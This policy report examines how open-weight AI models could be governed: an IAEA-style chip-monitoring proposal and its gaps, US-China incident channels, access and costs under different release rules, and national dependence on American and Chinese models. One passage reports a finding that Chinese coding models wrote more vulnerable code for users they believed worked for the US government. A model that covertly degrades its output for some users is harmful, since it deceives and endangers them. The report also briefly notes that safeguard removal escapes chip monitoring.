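Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposed in April 2026 that an international body monitor computing power instead of the distribution of AI models. He based the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

| | IAEA safeguards | Gomes's proposal for AI |
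|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Amounts of nuclear material | Operations used in training, type of architecture, number of parameters, completed safety tests, limits on where and how the model will operate |
| Records | Facility records, seals and cameras | Signed logs from the chips for every training run above a threshold |
| Routine checks | Scheduled and short-notice inspections | Scheduled reviews and regular check-ins by the chips |
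| Reasons for closer scrutiny | Information too incomplete for the agency to do its job | Activity that doesn't match the declaration, credible outside reports, missing reports, or a training run above an agreed size |
| Response to violations | Referral to the UN Security Council and General Assembly | Required corrections, then suspended certification, then referral to an enforcement body |

Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 H100s declares a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would finish it in about 29 days. If the logs show them working at that rate for 90 days, they performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and inspectors would ask about the undeclared two-thirds. The laboratory might have been serving customers or repeating a failed run, or it might have trained a second model in secret.

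The logs would come from a security module in a tamper-proof enclosure on each chip. The module could help prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the model. Gomes admits that doing this at scale is still a research problem. Manufacturers would have to build most of these modules into new chips, so existing chips would remain largely outside the system for years.

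One of his rules fits poorly with his defence of open models. He would tie the most heavily trained models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. Releasing a model's weights openly means letting anyone copy them, so the rule would effectively end open releases of frontier models.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Bomb-grade material is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure it. Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, leaves the store short by that amount, but copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors have nothing missing to find. Gomes himself calls the comparison functional, not literal, and notes that export controls have worked better on traceable goods than on software.

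Chips are easier to control than model weights but harder to control than plutonium. Inspectors can count them, though they can still be smuggled. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

Chip monitoring is also much better at detecting training than use. Once a laboratory has trained a model, the weights can be moved without the chips. Compressed to 4 bits, GLM-5.2's weights would fit in the memory of five H100s, too few for an international agency to search for. The logs would also not record the removal of safeguards, which takes too little computing power to reach any likely threshold. Gomes criticises the EU's thresholds for missing this, but his own logging rule has the same gap.

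Getting countries to agree may be harder than building the technology. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. As an incentive, Gomes proposes looser export controls on chips that contain the security modules. China might not want chips that an international body could slow down, and Gomes acknowledges that even US allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. To reduce that worry, he would require several parties to approve any restriction and independent auditors to check the records.

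In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An inspection agency with real powers therefore seems unlikely in the near future.

### Does closing open models hide the risk?

Gomes wants to monitor chips because he thinks that closing open models without offering a supervised alternative would drive some users to unofficial copies and smuggled chips, and others to foreign cloud companies or suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then know less about who was using powerful models, and might not have made anyone safer.

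His evidence is indirect. The smuggling case shows that people evade limits on chips. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows people getting around an employer's ban, but most of them were presumably using ordinary hosted services, whose providers can see what they do.

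The best reply is that developers already can't see who runs a downloaded model on a private server, so withholding the next model's weights might move some users to hosted services that keep logs. Also, if the new model is far ahead of every open alternative, withholding its weights denies attackers that capability until someone else matches it.

Gomes's argument is therefore strongest when an equally good open model already exists, and weakest for a model with a new and dangerous ability. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks in extreme cases. He also considers a compromise in which governments restrict downloads but subsidise access to monitored cloud services. This would probably keep many legitimate users where they can be monitored, though it would do little about people determined to avoid supervision.

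### Coordinating open releases

Governments that favour open models would still need to coordinate, mainly on what developers do before publication. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding which advanced models developers should publish. The declaration from the international summit in Paris that February supported open-source AI but didn't address the particular problems of advanced models. It had 64 signatories, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

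Shared evaluations before release would be the most useful step. British and American testers have already examined Kimi K3 together, so two governments can divide the work. To rely on each other's results, they would have to agree on the test tasks, including some secret ones, and on how to remove a model's safeguards before testing it. The hardest thing to agree on would be what result should stop a release. Without that agreement, a government could see the same alarming results as the others and still let its developer release the model.

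Reports of incidents involving open models would mostly come from victims, cloud companies and security firms, not from developers. Common documentation would help those reporting recognise when incidents in Brazil and Japan involved the same model. It could list each model's exact version, the model it was built from, its test results and its known flaws. Attackers would not document their modified copies, but most companies could document theirs and would then know whether a newly discovered flaw affected them.

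These measures ask less of governments than joint licensing does, since nobody has to refuse a sale.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed on a small part of what coordination would require. They held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it did not continue after the change of US administration. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to restart talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

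After their summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, points out that the White House announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

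Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that likely cases include an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking an American laboratory's runaway test for a deliberate attack. But Washington can only report incidents it knows about, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. In July, OpenAI connected its own models to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

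On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be a first step toward shared evaluations, though exchanging methods is much less than testing models together or accepting each other's results. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

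Neither the United States nor China has promised the other access to models or chips. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented computing power two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

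## Who gains and who loses access under each approach

The United States and China can bargain with each other over models and chips, but most other countries have to choose from what those two supply. So do most companies, universities and individuals. Their access depends on the rules for distributing a model and on whether they can afford to run it.

### The same model under four sets of rules

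Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at both office work and hacking. The developer could publish the weights, offer hosted access to anyone who signs up, or admit only vetted users. Its government could instead require licences that depend on the customer's country for both the weights and hosted use.

| Group | Open weights | Hosted access for all | Vetted access | Country-based licensing |
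|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Own a small model, or use a large one through a host | Easiest access, on the developer's terms | A filtered version at most | Depends on nationality or location |
| Small firms | Low prices and freedom to adapt | A quick start, but exposed to price and policy changes | Delay or refusal | Domestic firms gain over foreign ones |
| Researchers | Can study and alter the model | Can mostly just ask questions | Deeper access for a few | Foreign researchers may lose access |
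| Security defenders | Private use without a provider's filters | Filters block some of their work | Best tools for those admitted | Domestic defenders come first |
| Allied governments | Keep their copy, but can't count on the next version | Full service until someone withdraws it | Depends on being a partner | Better terms than most, but revocable |
| Poorer countries | A free file that needs expensive hardware | Cheapest way to use a large model | Few organisations qualify | Likely to wait longest |
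| Rival states | Full access if they have the chips | Access through false accounts; can distil | Must steal accounts or weights | The main target, but can use intermediaries |
| Criminals | Full access if they can run it | Face filters and account closures | Must steal or deceive | Little effect on domestic criminals |
| Large developers and cloud firms | Cloud firms gain; closed developers face cheaper rivals | Closed developers gain most | Developers keep control but lose sales | Both lose foreign customers |

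Hosted access is easiest for ordinary users because it works on any phone, but Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls published weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites a January 2026 order in which a federal judge required OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such record with a provider. New laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 is more than twenty times that size.

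Small firms often care more about price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to the House report that Uren discusses. A start-up that pays $1,000 a month for a Chinese model could pay up to $30,000 for the same number of tokens from an American one. Country-based licensing would add another inequality, since a start-up in Boston could use a model that its competitor in Nairobi could not.

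Researchers who study how models work benefit most from published weights. But developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, so safety testers need vetted access. RUSI finds no shared understanding of how much access is enough, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but developers are reluctant to grant it because the office is a regulator.

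Security defenders benefit more from vetted access than from open weights if they are approved, because a company in Anthropic's highest tiers can use a stronger model than any it could download. A company still waiting for approval is better off with a weaker model it already has, as Hugging Face was in July.

Country-based licensing does little about domestic criminals, because nationality is a poor guide to intent. As written, the June order would have let an American fraudster keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a doctor in Leeds. The R Street Institute asks whether gating controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. Making a capability harder to use is worthwhile against a criminal with little money or skill, but much less so against a foreign intelligence service.

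How much a rival state gains from an open release depends on the models it can already build or download. A published American model might save Chinese laboratories a few months. A country that cannot train a large model would gain far more, but it can already download Chinese models.

Developers also gain from publishing. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* quotes Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who says a company that publishes benefits from an ecosystem "it did not have to build entirely by itself". She thinks this particularly helps a company trying to catch up. The leading company has less reason to publish, because it already has the customers.

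### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Holding the weights alone requires at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5).

The model also needs working memory for the text in each conversation, so a long document or a second user takes up more. Data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight, so a university would need three servers, or 24 chips. Together they hold 1.92 terabytes, leaving about 360 gigabytes of working memory. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $720,000, not including the rest of the servers, the networking or the electricity.

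The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The centre is meant to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. Chips for one copy of K3 would take about 17% of the grant, which also has to pay for storage and networking. The users would share that one model, and some of them want to train their own.

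Adapting K3 is harder still. Common training methods need around 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, because they store corrections and other running totals as well as the weights. Retraining all of K3 this way would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 chips. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added numbers, but they may not be enough to train the model in a language it handles very poorly.

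A small state might also have trouble buying the chips. Under the November 2026 rule on advanced chips, an American supplier needs a licence to send H100s to Brazil or Malaysia. A Brazilian university could therefore download K3 without permission but still have to wait for the US government to approve the chip shipment. Cost and chip controls also keep out some criminals, but they filter users by money and location rather than trustworthiness, so a hostile intelligence service can probably get 24 chips more easily than a university can.

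Many users would do better with a smaller model. SK Telecom's A.X K1, part of a South Korean government programme, has 519 billion parameters. The company trained it on more than 1,000 chips for about 73 days, but at 4 bits per parameter the weights would fit on four 80-gigabyte chips. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned a smaller model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

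### Third-party hosting

A university that can't afford 24 chips can pay a hosting company to run K3. At $2 per chip per hour, the hardware costs about $420,000 a year. If 100 universities shared it, each would pay about $4,200, plus a share of the host's other costs and profit. For a poorer country, access to a hosted service makes more practical difference than the right to download K3.

Using an open-weight model through a host has the usual drawbacks of hosted access, including the risk that a government orders the host to stop. Open weights improve on ordinary hosted access mainly by giving customers a choice of hosts. If an American company drops K3, a European one may still offer it, whereas nobody else can offer Claude without Anthropic's agreement. K3's licence narrows the choice somewhat, because it limits resale by high-revenue companies.

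Hosting can also make a customer depend on two companies at once. For example, The Straits Times notes that Z.ai, a Chinese company, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. A customer who uses them there relies on Z.ai for new versions and on Amazon, an American company, to keep the service running.

### How much others depend on American and Chinese models

The most quoted figure on Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models handled about 61% of its tokens in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Manhattan Institute puts the share of Chinese open-weight models at 1.2% in late 2024, and the share of all Chinese laboratories at more than 45% by April 2026. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, found that the Chinese share nearly tripled between January and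 August.

The data comes from one platform, whose customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily. It doesn't include a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a company that runs Qwen on its own servers. The House report warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because it leaves out private servers, but the data could equally overstate their share of the whole market.

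A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. If the other models on OpenRouter cost ten times as much per token on average, the Chinese models' 61% of tokens would account for only about 14% of spending. People may also use a cheap model for long, routine jobs and an expensive one for the few requests that matter most.

Download counts have a similar weakness. One company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, while another downloads it once for 10,000 employees. Counting the derivative models people build is somewhat better, because making one takes effort. The Manhattan Institute reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times the total for Meta's models.

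Governments have chosen differently from developers. CNAS tracked 184 national AI projects in 67 countries up to June 2026, and about 63 of them involved building or adapting a model. Only 25 of these disclosed which existing model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Projects in six countries use Chinese models: Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and technology from the company 01.AI in Kazakhstan.

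The preference for Llama partly reflects when these projects began. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, lists national models based on Llama in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile. It also finds that Qwen gained one new national project every quarter in 2025, while Mistral gained none after February. Meta has since decided that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its original form, but plans to publish a later version. Countries that built on Llama can keep the models they have but may need a different supplier for their next one.

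About 40% of the model projects now start from scratch. This reduces dependence on foreign weights but not on foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another. Starting from scratch also costs much more than adapting an existing model. In Africa and Central Asia, adapted open models account for nearly 80% of national AI activity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

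Chinese models may also pose security risks to their users. According to the Manhattan Institute, the consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. This could be deliberate or an accident of training. Either way, a government that relies on such a model should check the code it writes, and smaller countries may have few people who can do that.

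### Reactions to the June shutdown

Foreign governments took the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly as a warning about dependence. At the G7 summit that month, France's President Macron raised the matter over lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that Washington's power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on their models. RUSI reports that the summit produced nothing conclusive. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that people abroad worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the models' dangerous abilities. It suggests this could change if AI caused serious harm across borders.

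Some apparent reactions to the order must have begun before it. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Qwen two days after the order, but it could hardly have built the model in that time. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" at about the same time. Lawfare (2026) had already described countries in February as hedging against possible US restrictions on access.

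India had also begun before June. It has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, and many of the recent ones followed an AI summit in Delhi in February. The index can't show much about the effect of the shutdown, because its data end in June. Governments announced 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months.

The shutdown also made American AI harder to sell. In the last week of June, the State Department expanded Pax Silica, a US-led group meant to reduce reliance on Chinese AI and chip supplies. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) notes that the industry was still dealing with the Anthropic order at the time. Companies can offer some reassurance. After Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit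 takes much longer than the roughly 90 minutes Anthropic had to comply in June.

### Export-grade models

A government that worries about foreign users could give them a weaker model instead of none. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects Washington to move towards giving most countries good models but only close allies the best ones. Other customers might get fewer tools, wait longer for access, or be monitored more closely.

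The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes a precedent from the 1980s, when US officials argued for years over whether India could buy an American supercomputer and the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. The machine kept its power once it arrived, whereas the developer of a hosted model can reduce the model's abilities at any time, perhaps under government pressure. An Indian ministry might not notice at first, though it could run the same test questions every week and compare the results.

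A weaker export version would often be much better than a shutdown. The hospital in Leeds doesn't need a model with advanced hacking skills to write discharge letters, but an Indian bank might need one to find flaws in its own software. Attackers would not necessarily be limited to the export version, so the bank could end up defending itself with worse tools than the attackers have.

Some countries could negotiate better terms. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and the Gulf states have money and energy. Chicago Policy Review points out that this advantage may not last, because the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more reason it has to develop a domestic one. A country like Ghana has little to bargain with.

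Chicago Policy Review therefore proposes that the United States tell allies what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would report incidents, meet common security standards and limit onward transfers. These promises would need to define emergencies narrowly, since Washington could have called the June order an emergency measure. A guaranteed notice period for ordinary changes would probably help most users more, because it would give them time to move to another model.

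### Depending on China instead

Chinese open models protect users from an American shutdown, but not from a change of policy in Beijing. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry had discussed options as severe as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The October draft is much milder because it offers automatic licences for open releases. CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, still sees it as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke similarly judges, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

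The US government can have a hosted service withdrawn the same day, whereas the Chinese government can stop the release of new weights but can't delete the copies that people already have. A company using Chinese weights would therefore have months or years to find a replacement. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) accordingly describes the risk to Indian businesses as uncertainty over future releases, deployment and commercial use.

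Future models may also be harder to run, even if China keeps publishing them. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 18 for K3.

That would make free weights less useful to countries with little hardware. Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment it once sold abroad, because the cheap part creates demand for everything else needed to use it. Malaysia has described Chinese open models as "something you can control". A country can control the weights it downloads, but it has less control over the data centre if a Chinese company builds and runs it. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

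### Fairness between countries

The Cairo Review uses three arguments from political philosophy to criticise US restrictions on AI chips and models. Aaron James argues that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. If a bank in Frankfurt can use the best models and a bank in Nairobi can't, the rules add to an advantage the German bank already had. The second argument, from Laura Valentini's work on coercion, is that a country that controls something others need must be able to justify its restrictions to the people who live under them. Charles Beitz's work suggests that countries with closely connected economies owe each other a fair share of essential resources, which may now include computing power and AI models.

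The argument about coercion is strongest for a service that people already rely on. American companies encouraged foreign customers to build on their models, so cutting those customers off seems worse than never having offered the service. The argument from fair trade is weaker on its own, because much of the disadvantage comes from a lack of money. Researchers in Nairobi would still have too few chips if the United States lifted every restriction, so a government that cared about fair access would have to help pay for it as well as permit it.

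Supporters of restrictions reply that the same models are useful to adversaries, and that a long American lead leaves more time to develop AI safely. Anthropic also worries that authoritarian governments could use powerful models to repress their own people, so giving such a government a fair share of access may harm its citizens. People in poorer countries also have reason to want hacking tools kept scarce, since their hospitals may have fewer staff to repair the damage from an attack.

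These are good reasons to keep a dangerous capability from a hostile army, but poor reasons to exclude every foreigner from a model used mostly for office work. The Cairo Review also doubts that controls always work, citing Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the rules on sales to China. It warns that governments can use security as an excuse to protect their own companies. It goes too far in suggesting that claims of justice perhaps can't be weighed against security at all, though it concedes that security concerns "can't be entirely dismissed".

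Its practical advice is that restrictions should cover only truly strategic technology and that smaller countries should pool their resources. If ten universities shared the 24 chips for K3, each would pay $72,000 instead of $720,000. They would still need people who could maintain the system, and in some countries the supplier would need an American licence.
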